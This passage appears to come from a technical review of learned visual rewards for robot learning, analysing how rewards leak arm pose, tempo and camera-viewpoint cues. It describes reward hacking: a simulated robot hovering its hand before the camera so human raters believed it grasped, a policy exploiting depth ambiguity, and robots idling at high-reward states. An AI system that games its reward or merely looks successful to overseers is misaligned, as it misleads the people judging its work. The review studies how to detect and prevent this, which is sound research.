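Five networks are too few to show that worse scores go with better policies, and Alakuijala and colleagues note that longer training might have helped the time-contrastive network that did worse. But the scores were likely to be uninformative anyway, because a network can order the frames of a successful clip by following the hand. The test never includes a hand in the final position beside an object that has not moved, which is the situation the robot found. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about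 progress rewards in general and recommend testing on failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

### Lowering the reward for states the learner reaches

If the training videos contain no failures, the learner's own attempts can supply them. Ayalew and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *PROGRESSOR*. Their progress reward takes an initial frame, the current frame and a goal frame, and predicts a normal distribution over the fraction of the task completed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reward is

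r = μ − 0.4 · H

where H is the entropy of the distribution, which grows with σ, so uncertain estimates earn less.

While the robot practises, a procedure called push-back keeps adjusting the reward model. It trains the model to predict 0.9μ instead of its current estimate μ for frames from the robot's recent attempts, and continues training it on the expert videos with their ordinary progress labels. If the model gives 0.8 to an arm posed beside a closed drawer, push-back sets a target of 0.72, and ten full rounds would lower the estimate to about 0.28. The expert videos contain no such scene, so training on them does little to restore the estimate. If the robot opens the drawer, its frames resemble late expert frames, and training on the expert labels raises the estimate again.

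Ayalew and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, with 100 expert runs for each. On opening a drawer and using a hammer, their method achieved higher returns than five earlier methods with only 10% of the training budget. Removing push-back hurt performance on several tasks, most of all on opening a door and hammering. Without it, the reward still beat all five earlier methods on drawer opening, so push-back does not explain the whole advantage.

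Push-back also hurt performance on a task that only required the arm to reach a point. Returns declined as training continued, and they declined less without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suggest that the robot soon behaved much like the expert but push-back kept penalising it. Discriminator rewards have the same weakness, as the gripper experiment showed, because a competent learner's images are still labelled "learner".

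The push-back experiments used expert videos of the same simulated robot, so the body did not change. For a real UR5 arm, Ayalew and colleagues learned the reward from about 1.29 million frames of Epic-Kitchens, without push-back, and then froze it. They recorded 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks, half of them failures. In the failed drawer openings, for instance, the robot missed the handle by a few centimetres. They then trained a policy to copy the demonstrations, using the reward to weight each recorded action.

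Policies trained this way succeeded more often on average than those trained with three other learned rewards, most clearly when opening a drawer and pushing a block. This is encouraging evidence that a reward learned from human video can help a robot learn from a mixture of good and bad attempts. The experiments are a weak test for exploitation, because the policies copied recorded actions and could not discover new ways of raising the reward. They also did not apply push-back to a reward learned from human video while a new robot practises, the combination that would address HOLD's failure most directly.

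### Rewarding the object's motion

Another remedy is to ignore the arm and reward only the object's movement, as several object-tracking rewards do. Verghese and Atkeson learned such a reward from human video in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* and compared it with a goal-image distance on a real robot.

They began with first-person videos of people doing the task. Existing vision software located the relevant object, such as a microwave, and tracked points on it from frame to frame. They then trained a network to predict where each point would be in the next frame, given the current image, the points' positions and the fraction of the video that had elapsed. When the robot makes an attempt, the same software tracks the object's points, and the reward compares their actual movement with the predicted movement:

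rₜ = Σ max(cos(Δp_predicted, Δp_observed), 0)

The sum runs over the tracked points. The cosine is 1 when a point moves in exactly the predicted direction and 0 when it moves at right angles to that direction. Movement in the opposite direction also gives no reward. An arm that reaches its final pose without moving the object receives no reward.

Verghese and Atkeson compared HOLD with VIP, an image encoder trained on first-person human video that similarly rewards a robot for approaching a goal image. With each reward, a Franka arm started from the same policy, learned from 10 demonstrations, and made 100 practice attempts. They repeated each training run three times and measured success over 20 attempts per run.

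| Task | Before practice | After practice with motion prediction | After practice with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold cloth | 45.0% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40.0% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

The robot did worse on all three tasks after practicing with VIP's reward. On cloth folding, the average and the spread between runs imply that two of the three runs ended at 0% and the other at 25%. In one run, the robot skipped the first corner of the cloth, moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner, where the gripper appears in the goal image, and stopped there. This is the same failure seen with HOLD, but on real hardware and with a different reward learned from human video.

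Verghese and Atkeson also compared the two rewards on an attempt where the robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave some positive reward, while the motion-prediction reward gave none because the microwave had not moved. This is direct evidence that VIP's reward responds to something other than the door, but it is not a matched test of arm pose.

The comparison somewhat favours motion prediction, because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task, whereas VIP is a single general model that receives a goal image. In simulation, where the robot practised far more, the two methods did about equally well at opening a cabinet, but motion prediction was clearly better on the microwave. Limiting the reward to the object does seem to matter. When Verghese and Atkeson let the network predict the motion of every point in the scene, the reward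 became noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. This change also removed their correction for camera movement in the human videos, so including the arm's motion may not be the only reason.

Rewarding the object's motion created a different problem. In early tests the reward was always between 0 and 1, and finishing the task ended the episode, so the robot learned to keep moving the object and collecting reward instead of finishing. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward, which made it negative at every step unless the object moved exactly as predicted. The cosine still doesn't measure distance, so a small nudge in the right direction gets the same reward as a full pull on the door.

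## Motion tempo: rewards that follow elapsed time

A robot can change how fast it works, within the limits of its motors and gripper, so tempo is another cue it can control. A learned reward can depend on tempo because its formula compares the robot with a video moment by moment, or because its training labels count elapsed time as progress.

### Following a human video at its original speed

Time-contrastive networks (TCN), a method from 2018, have a clock in the reward formula. The encoder f learns from the same kind of objective as HOLD's time-contrastive version. The reward at step t is

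rₜ = −d(f(sₜ), f(gₜ))

where sₜ is the robot's current image, gₜ is frame t of a human video of the task, and d is a distance between embeddings.

Suppose the video has 40 frames and the robot works at half the person's speed. At step 20, the robot has done only what the person did by frame 10, but the reward compares it with frame 20. A robot that works twice as fast as the person also loses reward, because it has finished by step 20, when the video shows the task half done. The same open drawer can therefore earn different rewards at different times, so the reward leaks the person's timing by design. A robot earns the most reward by matching that timing exactly.

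Alakuijala and colleagues compared TCN with HOLD, whose goal-image reward does not depend on elapsed time. They gave TCN three human videos per task, from a collection filmed to resemble the robot's scene, and trained five policies on each video. Even these videos transferred poorly, especially on Pushing, and HOLD's time-contrastive version did better on both tasks tested. They attribute the poor transfer to slight differences in starting state, cropping or speed, but did not vary these one at a time, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from tempo.

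### Matching stages between fast and slow videos

Zakka and colleagues removed the reward's dependence on elapsed time in XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning). Their encoder learns through temporal cycle-consistency, which finds corresponding stages in two videos of the same task without labels. It takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the closest embedding in the other, and then matches that frame back to the first video in the same way. If the embeddings capture the stage of the task, this round trip should end at the starting frame.

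Let u₁, u₂, … be the embeddings of the frames in one video and v₁, v₂, … those in the other. Choosing the single closest frame would be an abrupt operation that is hard to train through, so the method takes a weighted average called a soft nearest neighbour. For frame t of the first video, this is

ṽ = Σₖ αₖvₖ, where αₖ = exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖uₜ − vⱼ‖²).

Close frames get nearly all the weight. The second step, cycling back, gives each frame k of the first video a probability

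βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ṽ − uⱼ‖²).

The expected frame number on return is μ = Σₖ βₖk, and the loss is (μ − t)². Training minimises the average of this loss over frames and pairs of videos, and it doesn't require labels for which body appears in which video.

An invented example shows why the videos can differ in length. Suppose each embedding is a single number. A fast video has three frames at 0, 3 and 6, and a slow one has five at 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. Frame 2 of the fast video puts 83% of its weight on frame 3 of the slow video and about 9% on each of the frames beside it. The weighted average of the slow video's embeddings is 3, which leads back to frame 2 of the fast video, so the loss is zero. The loss does not compare frame numbers from different videos, so it does not penalise the slow video for reaching the middle of the task later.

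The same loss discourages the encoder from giving different bodies different embeddings. Suppose the slow video shows a different gripper, which leads the encoder to add 10 to all five embeddings. The closest match to frame 1 of the fast video is now the slow video's first frame, whose embedding is 10. The closest match to 10 in the fast video is frame 3, so the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. The encoder can lower the loss by ignoring the gripper.

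However, cycle-consistency does not guarantee that the embeddings follow the task state. If every body sweeps its arm steadily from left to right during a successful run, an encoder that tracks only the sweep can also be cycle-consistent.

After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder and base the reward on the distance to the average goal embedding. The reward doesn't depend on the frame number, so a given image earns the same reward at step 20 and step 90. A slow robot collects more negative reward before it finishes, but this only encourages it to finish sooner.

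### Four held-out bodies

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional world in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone at the top of the screen. The agent is either one of three sticks of different lengths or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time.

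The 1,000 successful demonstrations collected from each agent had an average length of 48.0 for the long stick, 59.9 for the medium stick, 81.7 for the short stick and 110.8 for the gripper. These lengths are most likely in time steps, since the agents act eight times a second and practice episodes last 50 or 100 steps. If so, the long stick took about 6 seconds on average and the gripper about 14.

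Each of four XIRL experiments trained the encoder on three agents and used the resulting reward to train a policy for a fourth. Each policy's training was repeated five times, and true success was measured as the fraction of blocks in the zone. Policies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards in the comparison, and at least as fast as with the true reward, which increases only when a block enters the zone and so gives little guidance before then.

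These results are good evidence that the reward tolerates a change of body that includes a change of tempo. The long stick was faster on average than any agent in its training videos, and the gripper was slower. But run lengths varied widely within each body, with a standard deviation of 35.0 for the short stick, so a run of 110 steps would not have been unusual in the videos used to train the gripper's reward. Shape, strategy and duration changed together, and no experiment slowed one agent while holding the rest fixed.

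The baselines don't isolate the effect of tempo either. The version of TCN in this comparison used XIRL's goal distance as its reward instead of elapsed time, so the experiment compared encoder training methods. Another baseline, LIFS, pairs frames from different bodies on the assumption that they progress through the task at the same rate. It did worse than XIRL, but it also tended to collapse to useless embeddings unless training stopped early. All the demonstrations succeeded, so the tests also don't show how well XIRL works with videos of mixed quality.

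Zakka and colleagues also filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then another, using nine kinds of hand or tool. The average time ranged from 10.8 seconds for a bare hand to 38.1 seconds for a pair of clamps. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward ended at roughly half its value for a completed run. A reward that follows the pens should do this, but this is only one example, and the encoder had trained on all nine kinds of hand or tool.

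### Labelling progress by elapsed time

Cycle-consistency suits videos of a single task, which all pass through the same stages. Alakuijala and colleagues doubted whether it would work on a mixture of tasks. General progress rewards often use the simpler elapsed-time label t/T, which makes the learned reward depend on elapsed time again.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, point out that over any H frames, the label rises by

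(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

The label's rise per frame depends only on the length of the video. For example, at X-MAGICAL's average video lengths, 10 frames raise the label by 10/48 = 0.21 in a long-stick video and by 10/110.8 = 0.09 in a gripper video. The rise is the same whether the agent spends those frames delivering a block, waiting, or knocking a block back out of the zone. If an algorithm ranked frames by this rise, it would rank every frame of the shortest videos highest, including the mistakes.

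A gripper that did every part of the task 2.3 times more slowly would achieve less in 10 frames and should get the smaller rise, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.09 is not itself an error. Dividing by T corrects for a uniform change of speed, but not for pauses, retries, or a body that is slow at only one part of the task.

Suppose that both agents deliver their first block at frame 30, but the gripper then takes longer to deliver the other two. The label at frame 30 is 0.63 in the fast video and 0.27 in the slow one, although the task state is the same. A model that uses only the blocks minimises its error by predicting the average, 0.45, with a squared error of about 0.03 on each frame. A model that also detects the gripper can predict both labels exactly. Training therefore favours a reward that leaks cues from the body, because the body predicts how long the video will be.

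Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a model may use appearance, texture or speed to fit the differences between labels. They did not train a model on raw t/T labels to measure this.

### Correcting the labels with other episodes

UR-VC corrects the labels before any model trains on them. It assumes that similar states recur in many episodes at different times. If the label in episode e equals the true progress plus a timing error, g = p + εₑ, then averaging the labels of similar states over independent episodes should cancel much of the error.

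For each frame, the method searches every other episode for the most similar image, using embeddings from SigLIP-2, a general-purpose image encoder. It takes at most one match from each episode, because neighbouring frames in an episode share the same timing error. It considers only frames whose labels are within 0.3 of the original frame's label, and it discards matches with a cosine similarity below 0.90. The corrected label is the average of the remaining matches' labels. For example, if a frame is labelled 0.60 and its matches in four other episodes are labelled 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the corrected label is 0.475.

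Zhao and colleagues applied this correction to 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes, a task in which grasps often slip and wrinkles return. At least 98% of the frames had a close enough match in another recording. In 13.4% of frames, the corrected progress label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, whereas raw t/T labels can only rise. In one recording, the corrected label fell when a grasp slipped and the cloth wrinkled again.

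The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, partly because the method limits each correction to 0.3. If an episode ended with the cloth in a heap, its last frame would have a raw label of 1, and the corrected label could not fall below 0.7. The method also assumes that similar images mean similar progress. In a dataset with several bodies, the closest matches might come mostly from episodes with the same body, and averaging them would preserve that body's typical timing.

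Zhao and colleagues then used the corrected labels to train a robot policy. They marked the 20% of frames with the largest gain in progress as good examples, and had the trained policy act as it would in those frames. It succeeded in 142 of 180 attempts (78.9%), compared with 131 (72.8%) for a policy trained without the marks. A gap of this size could easily be chance, and eight of the eleven extra successes came from one of the six table coverings. The experiment didn't test a new robot body. It also didn't include a policy trained with marks from raw t/T labels, so it doesn't show that the correction itself helped.

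### Changing how often the video is sampled

If a reward model receives every second frame of a video, the robot appears to move twice as fast. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on a reward model that estimates how much progress was made between a "before" image and an "after" image.

Tan and colleagues' labels already reduce the effect of tempo. People mark the key moments that divide each demonstration into stages, and the method samples the same number of frames from every stage. With three stages, each covers a third of the progress, even if one lasts 10 frames and another 60. Elapsed time still determines the labels within a stage. The method also balances the training pairs so that a given amount of progress appears with both short and long time gaps, which makes the gap a poor predictor of progress.

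In the test, Tan and colleagues had the model estimate progress for shuffled frames, then correlated the resulting order with the true one. The sparse setting used only the key moments, the medium setting added evenly spaced frames between them, and the dense setting sampled evenly across the whole recording. The table gives averages over seven datasets of robot and human video. GVL and VLAC are earlier progress models.

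| Model | Sparse | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, 8B, several cameras | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B, one camera | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| VLAC | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| GVL | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Robo-Dopamine's scores barely changed. Tan and colleagues write that the earlier models tend to get worse with denser sampling, but VLAC's average actually improved.

This is only weak evidence that the reward tolerates changes of tempo. Sampling changes which frames the model receives, whereas a robot that moves faster may also push, grasp or drop things differently. The score also depends only on order, so a reward that rose by 0.21 over a stretch of video would get the same score as one that rose by 0.09, or one that only tracked elapsed time.

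The original 8B Robo-Dopamine model's high score for order did not carry over to a harder test, a 2026 benchmark that includes many failed attempts. The model correctly classified whether progress had risen, fallen or stayed about the same between two frames only 49.8% of the time. Its accuracy was lower on successful runs, at 39.7%, so overrating failures can't be the whole explanation.

### Time labels on stalled and failed attempts

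That benchmark comes from *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gives the clearest evidence on how time labels affect a reward model. The benchmark contains 1,101 recordings of 90 tasks that the paper's model had not trained on, and about 60% of the recordings end without success. Human reviewers checked or corrected the progress label of every frame. Some clips stop partway through a successful run, which reveals whether a model treats the end of any video as the end of the task.

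Yuheng receives a few images from one successful demonstration, each with a stated amount of progress, and places a new image on that scale. Liu and colleagues trained one version of the same architecture on t/T labels and another on labels from a large AI model, which judged each frame against a written description of the task's stages. The table shows how often each version placed the final frame in the correct third of the progress scale, and its average error over all frames.

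| Model size | Labels | Final frame in the right third | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Elapsed time | 60.3% | 21.9 |
| 4B | Task stage | 74.1% | 11.3 |
| 27B | Elapsed time | 50.6% | 24.6 |
| 27B | Task stage | 78.7% | 9.8 |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one when trained with time labels but better when trained with stage labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model learns the elapsed-time shortcut more thoroughly, but this explanation is uncertain because the two sizes were also trained in different ways. The time-label version learned only from successful runs and compared frames within a single video, while the stage-label version also learned from failures and compared frames across videos, so the gains can't be attributed to the labels alone.

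Individual recordings show the direction of the error more clearly. In one, a robot lifts a fork and drops it outside the target box. True progress falls from 70% to 0%, and Yuheng's estimate falls from 68% to 3%. But Robometer, whose training includes t/T labels, gives 71% after the drop.

Liu and colleagues also come close to a matched test of tempo. They gave Yuheng reference images from one video of a person stacking three paper cups, then scored that video and three others filmed at different speeds. From each video, they took the frame with the estimate closest to 60%. All four frames showed the same stage, with the middle cups held above the last one. They were frames 23, 24, 20 and 27, with estimates of 62%, 59%, 49% and 54%. The 13-point spread for nearly the same task state is a rough upper limit on leakage in this example, because each video had only 32 frames and the stage changed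 quickly between them. They did not train a policy with the reward.

### Whether a policy exploits tempo

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, did train policies, and they varied the supervision more carefully. They started from a reward model trained on t/T labels and continued its training in several ways. The best version added progress relations, which are annotations of moments when a robot stalled, lost ground or recovered. If a cup falls and the robot picks it up again, the annotation states that progress was lower after the fall than before it or after the recovery, without giving any of these states a number. For a frame after the fall with predicted progress p, the loss is

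max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

where m is a required margin. With 0.60 before the fall, 0.65 after the recovery and a margin of 0.05, a prediction of 0.70 incurs a loss of 0.15² = 0.0225, and any prediction up to 0.55 incurs none.

On 46 recordings in which a robot lost progress and never regained it, the model trained on time labels alone satisfied 41.6% of the annotated relations. Adding the relations to training raised this to 54.5%. Nie and colleagues then trained policies on four simulated tasks. The average success rate over the course of training was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% with relations added. It was 19.1% when they kept the extra recordings but removed the relation loss, so the improvement came from the relations rather than the additional data.

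This is good evidence that a reward trained only on elapsed time can make a policy learn more slowly. But slow learning is not exploitation. The policies also received a genuine reward for completing the task, and the learned reward entered only as the difference

γpₜ₊₁ − pₜ

between successive progress estimates. Over a whole episode, the discounted differences cancel and leave only −p₀, the estimate at the start, provided the estimate counts as zero once the episode ends. A distorted estimate can therefore slow the search for a good policy, but in theory it cannot change which policy is best. The setup protects against the very behaviour that a test for exploitation would look for.

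Tan and colleagues removed this protection in one of their experiments. They rewarded the plain increase in progress, pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, without the factor γ on the new estimate. With discounting, the total reward then becomes

−p₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹pₜ, summed from t = 1,

so a robot keeps earning reward by staying wherever its estimated progress is high. Average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, as robots reached a state that was nearly good enough and stayed there. This resembles exploitation, but the cause was the way the reward combined the estimates, and the robots had no need to change their tempo. The full version has a weak point of its own, because it counts a task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. If moving at a familiar pace could push the estimate past that threshold, the cancellation would not prevent a robot from exploiting it.

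None of these studies shows a policy raising its reward by changing its tempo. There is fairly strong evidence that time labels distort rewards, particularly on stalled and failed attempts, but weaker evidence that rewards respond to speed itself. Researchers could test for exploitation by training a new robot on a frozen t/T reward without a separate success signal, letting it vary its speed, and checking whether the reward rises while the drawer stays shut.

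## Camera placement: poses that look like success from one viewpoint

A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case in a few sentences and gives no success rates, so it is best read as an early anecdote.

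The pose misled the people who were giving feedback. In this method, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A network r̂ then learns a reward that makes their choices as likely as possible under the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

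where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total rewards over the two clips. Suppose that people prefer a hand hovering in front of the object to a hand waving about in nine comparisons out of ten. The best fit then gives the hovering clip 2.2 more reward, because log 9 is about 2.2. If people also can't tell hovering from a real grasp, and choose each half the time, the best fit gives both the same reward. Hovering is easier to do, so the robot has no reason to learn to grasp.

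Even a reward network given the exact position of every joint and object would have learned to reward hovering, because people preferred those clips. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate how inaccurate human feedback can corrupt a reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves more generally that when people observe only part of what happens, training on their feedback favours policies according to how good they "look to the human".

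The 2017 robot exploited its reward, but the reward had not been transferred to a new body, because people were judging the same robot that was being trained.

### A student project with a vision-language model

In 2025, three students in a Stanford reinforcement learning course tested whether the same thing would happen with a model as the judge. They used FetchReach, a simulated task where a robot arm must move its gripper to a red target in mid-air. The judge, a general-purpose model called Gemma-3 27B, received pictures of the scene and a text description of the goal, and returned a number that served as the reward.

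Before training a policy, the students compared the model's rewards with the true distance between gripper and target. When the two lay in a plane parallel to the image, rewards rose as the distance shrank, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was behind the other from the camera's viewpoint, the correlation was −0.2. For random positions it was only 0.1, so the reward generally didn't track distance well.

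The students then trained a policy on this reward and evaluated it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions fell in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. The students report that the policy earned high rewards from the model, but the gripper came within 0.05 units of the target, the threshold for success, in only 7% of attempts.

The direction of the errors is the best evidence of exploitation here. The policy had learned to line the gripper up with the target in the image but had learned little about depth. If it had failed to learn at all, the gripper would have ended up scattered around the target in every direction. The policy did not have to search for misleading poses to end up in one. If the reward is nearly flat along the camera's line of sight, training does little to move the gripper further once it reaches that line.

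To fix this, the students planned to randomise the camera, but they instead used a side view in half of the parallel simulations and a front view in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. They don't report training a policy on either view alone, so part of the gain could come from a better camera angle.

This small project covers one task, and training took about 35 hours, which limited the number of runs. Its discussion also gives the original success rate as 0% instead of 7%. But it compared the reward with true distance before and after training, which many published studies do not do. It did not test transfer to a new body, since the reward came from a general-purpose model and not from videos of other bodies doing the task.

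### Why one camera cannot fix the distance

The geometry explains why the gripper ended up on a line. In the standard pinhole model of a camera, a point X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it appears at the horizontal pixel position

u = f · X/Z

measured from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The vertical position follows the same rule. Only the ratio X/Z matters, so every point on a line through the camera appears at the same pixel.

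Suppose that f is 500 pixels, the target is at (0.10, 0, 1.0) and the gripper is at (0.07, 0, 0.7), with positions in metres. The target appears at 500 × 0.10/1.0 = 50 pixels and the gripper at 500 × 0.07/0.7 = 50 pixels, so they coincide in the image although they are 0.30 m apart. If the camera moves 0.2 m to the right, the target's horizontal position relative to the camera becomes −0.10 and the gripper's becomes −0.13. They then appear at −50 and −93 pixels, an easily visible gap of 43 pixels.

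Stacking has the same problem. Tu and colleagues point out that a cube standing behind another cube can look stacked on top of it from a single camera.

The new camera has to be off the original line of sight. If it moves along that line towards the target, the gripper and target still coincide in the image. Zooming in doesn't separate them because it multiplies both image positions by the same factor. Turning the camera on the spot doesn't separate them because both points stay on the same line through the camera.

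A single image contains some evidence of depth. A gripper 8 cm wide would span 57 pixels at 0.7 m but only 40 at 1.0 m, and shadows or a visible floor can also help. The white lines in OpenAI's scene provided this kind of evidence. A reward model that judged size well could therefore avoid the mistake, even though the geometry makes it easy to make.

When the evidence really is missing, though, a reward based on a single image cannot be both accurate and free of leakage. Suppose the gripper has reached the target in state x and stopped short in state x′, and the two states look identical from camera e but different from camera e′. A reward without leakage would give each state the same score from both cameras. Since x and x′ produce the same image from e, they must get the same score there, and therefore also from e′, even though the gap between the gripper and the target is visible from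 e′. Lower leakage across cameras is therefore not always an improvement, because a reward can achieve it by discarding depth.

This also complicates the distinction between fixed and controllable cues. The robot can't move a camera on a tripod, but it can choose where to put its gripper relative to the camera, and both of these robots exploited the reward that way.

### Using more than one camera

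Two cameras together can recover the missing distance. If they point the same way and stand a distance b apart, a point that appears at u₁ in one and u₂ in the other is at depth

Z = f · b / (u₁ − u₂).

In the example, the calculation is 500 × 0.2/(50 + 50) = 1.0 m for the target and 500 × 0.2/(50 + 93) = 0.7 m for the gripper.

In the students' method, each simulation had one view, which the model scored alone instead of combining images in this way. Using different cameras across simulations can still help if the policy cannot adapt its behaviour to the camera in use. Suppose that a gripper short of the target scores 0.9 from a camera where it lines up with the target and 0.2 from the other, while a gripper at the target scores 0.9 from both. Stopping short then scores 0.55 on average, compared with 0.9 for reaching the target. The two cameras' lines of sight to the target cross only there,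 so no other position looks right from both.

Averaging works less well when one camera has a poor view. Tu and colleagues tested Robometer, the video-language reward model, on cube picking without tuning it to the task. The best single camera gave a correlation of 0.788. Averaging its estimates with the worst camera's lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501. Weighting cameras by how well they saw the scene did not reliably help either. On a peg insertion task, it gave 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

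Tu and colleagues therefore tuned a version of Robometer to process two simultaneous images together. For each image patch, the model also receives the line of sight through it, described by a direction d and a moment c × d, where c is the camera's position. These numbers are enough to determine whether two lines of sight could meet. Across four simulated tasks, the error in estimated progress was 41 to 69% lower than when they averaged the estimates of an ordinary tuned model. Most of the gain came from letting the model combine the images internally. In a separate comparison on cube picking, adding the lines of sight lowered the error by only 10 to 14%.

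Those tests used recordings, but *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with different cameras. It added a visual reward to the ordinary task reward for simulated humanoid robots. This reward was based on ViCLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a written description. Front views often got higher scores for the same behaviour because more of the robot was visible.

On a difficult sitting task with a maximum return of 1,000, policies averaged 528 and 452 with the two cameras along the front-to-back axis, and 659 and 724 with the two side cameras. Policies averaged 757 when one of the four views was chosen at random for each recorded episode. The side views probably did better because they show the distance between the robot and the chair. The best camera setup depended on the task, since on running one fixed view reached 875 and random views reached 749. Each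 figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviations on the sitting task were all above 100, so the ranking of the cameras is uncertain.

The final reward function in this method takes the robot's simulated state as input instead of an image, so moving the camera after training would not change the reward. The viewpoint can still distort the scores from which the function learns, as it distorted people's choices in 2017. Because the policies also received the true task reward, the experiment shows which views are useful for learning, but not whether a robot would exploit a bad one.

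### Training a discriminator to ignore the camera

Another approach is to keep a single camera and make the reward independent of its viewpoint. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) was an early attempt. The demonstrator's videos come from one camera and the learner's from another, so an ordinary discriminator can tell them apart by viewpoint alone.

They divided the discriminator into three networks. A feature extractor F turns an image into a short list of numbers. One classifier uses these features to predict whether the behaviour is expert, and its output becomes the learner's reward. Another uses them to predict which of the two settings the image came from. Both classifiers train normally, but the signal from the setting classifier changes sign before it reaches F. The extractor therefore trains to minimise

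L_expert − λ · L_setting

where each L is a classifier's error and λ sets the balance between them. F improves by making expert behaviour easy to recognise and the setting hard to recognise.

The method also needs videos of unskilled behaviour from the demonstrator's camera. Without them, every image from that camera would show an expert, and the viewpoint would predict the expert label perfectly. The expert classifier receives features from two images four steps apart, so its input reflects movement as well as position.

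Stadie and colleagues tested this on three simple simulated tasks with 50-by-50-pixel images. In two of them, a point or a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, and the cameras differed by about 40 degrees. The target's colour also changed, as did the arm's length, which is a small change of body. The learner reached reasonable policies on all three tasks, and results were much worse without the setting classifier. On the point task, the final reward fell roughly in line with the increase in the angle between the cameras, while the arm's results were more erratic.

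The method failed on the third task, balancing a pendulum, when the camera moved. Stadie and colleagues explain that the scene has no target, so removing information about the viewpoint left too little information in the features. They therefore changed only the pendulum's colour. Setting λ too high on any task had a similar effect, because F discarded information faster than the expert classifier could learn to use it.

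The difficulty arises partly because skill also predicts the setting. Suppose half of the clips from the demonstrator's camera show success and none of the learner's do. A classifier using only success could then identify the setting 75% of the time, so training F to remove information about the viewpoint would also push it to remove information about success. This pressure fades as the learner improves, which would fit the instability that Stadie and colleagues saw early in training.

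When Żołna and colleagues tried this approach, it did not adequately stop their discriminator from relying on irrelevant features. Their tasks were harder, but the demonstrator and learner shared the same viewpoint, so the result is not direct evidence that the method fails when their viewpoints differ.

A later study, *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023), kept the viewpoint information instead of removing it. In an easy version of the point task, using a separate discriminator for each viewpoint led to the highest reward, while using a single discriminator without viewpoint information was among the worst approaches.

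### Separating task from viewpoint in DiTaR

DiTaR, the 2026 reward model from *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, is designed to separate the task from everything else without camera labels. It uses the written instruction to identify what counts as the task.

1. A frozen video network compresses a five-frame clip into a source part V₀ and a future part V₁.
2. An encoder produces a short code, z_irr, and a decoder learns to reconstruct V₁ from V₀, z_irr and the instruction. Because the instruction already describes the task, the limited space in z_irr should go to other visual details.
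3. Training freezes both networks and takes the instruction away from the decoder. A new encoder learns a code, z_rel, to put in its place. To reconstruct V₁ as before, z_rel has to recover from the video what the instruction used to provide.
4. Another network learns to predict z_rel from the preceding frames and the instruction.

The reward uses the error eₜ of that last prediction. A compatibility score, φₜ = exp(−eₜ), is near 1 when the robot's motion matches what the network has learned to expect for the task. The reward is the recent change in this score:

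rₜ = φₜ − φₜ₋₄

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over four steps, φ rises from 0.61 to 0.82 and the reward is the difference, 0.21. Using the difference gives some extra protection against the effects of a fixed camera. If an unusual viewpoint lowers φ by the same amount throughout a run, that amount cancels out.

However, z_rel may still encode the viewpoint, because it can carry any detail that helps reconstruct V₁. The prediction network also receives the preceding frames without the viewpoint separated out. Experiments are needed to measure how much the reward still depends on the camera.

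### What happens when only the view changes

The DiTaR experiments changed the camera view in recordings of successful runs but kept the execution the same. They compared DiTaR with three earlier rewards. ReWiND estimates progress, while VIPER and Diffusion Reward score how well a video fits a generative model trained on expert videos. The table shows how much each reward changed from its value on the original recording.

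| Change of view | DiTaR | ReWiND | Diffusion Reward | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shift, simulated runs | 24.3% | 59.5% | 42.8% | 44.6% |
| Camera shift, real runs | 4.2% | 60.8% | 32.3% | 10.2% |
| 8° turn, simulated runs | 28.3% | 55.0% | 44.7% | 40.9% |
| 8° turn, real runs | 4.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 16.1% |
| 1.25× zoom, one simulated run | 1.4% | 42.2% | 33.5% | 314.1% |

In a button-pressing task, zooming lowered VIPER's reward and raised Diffusion Reward's for much of the run, while DiTaR's reward curves with and without zoom largely overlapped.

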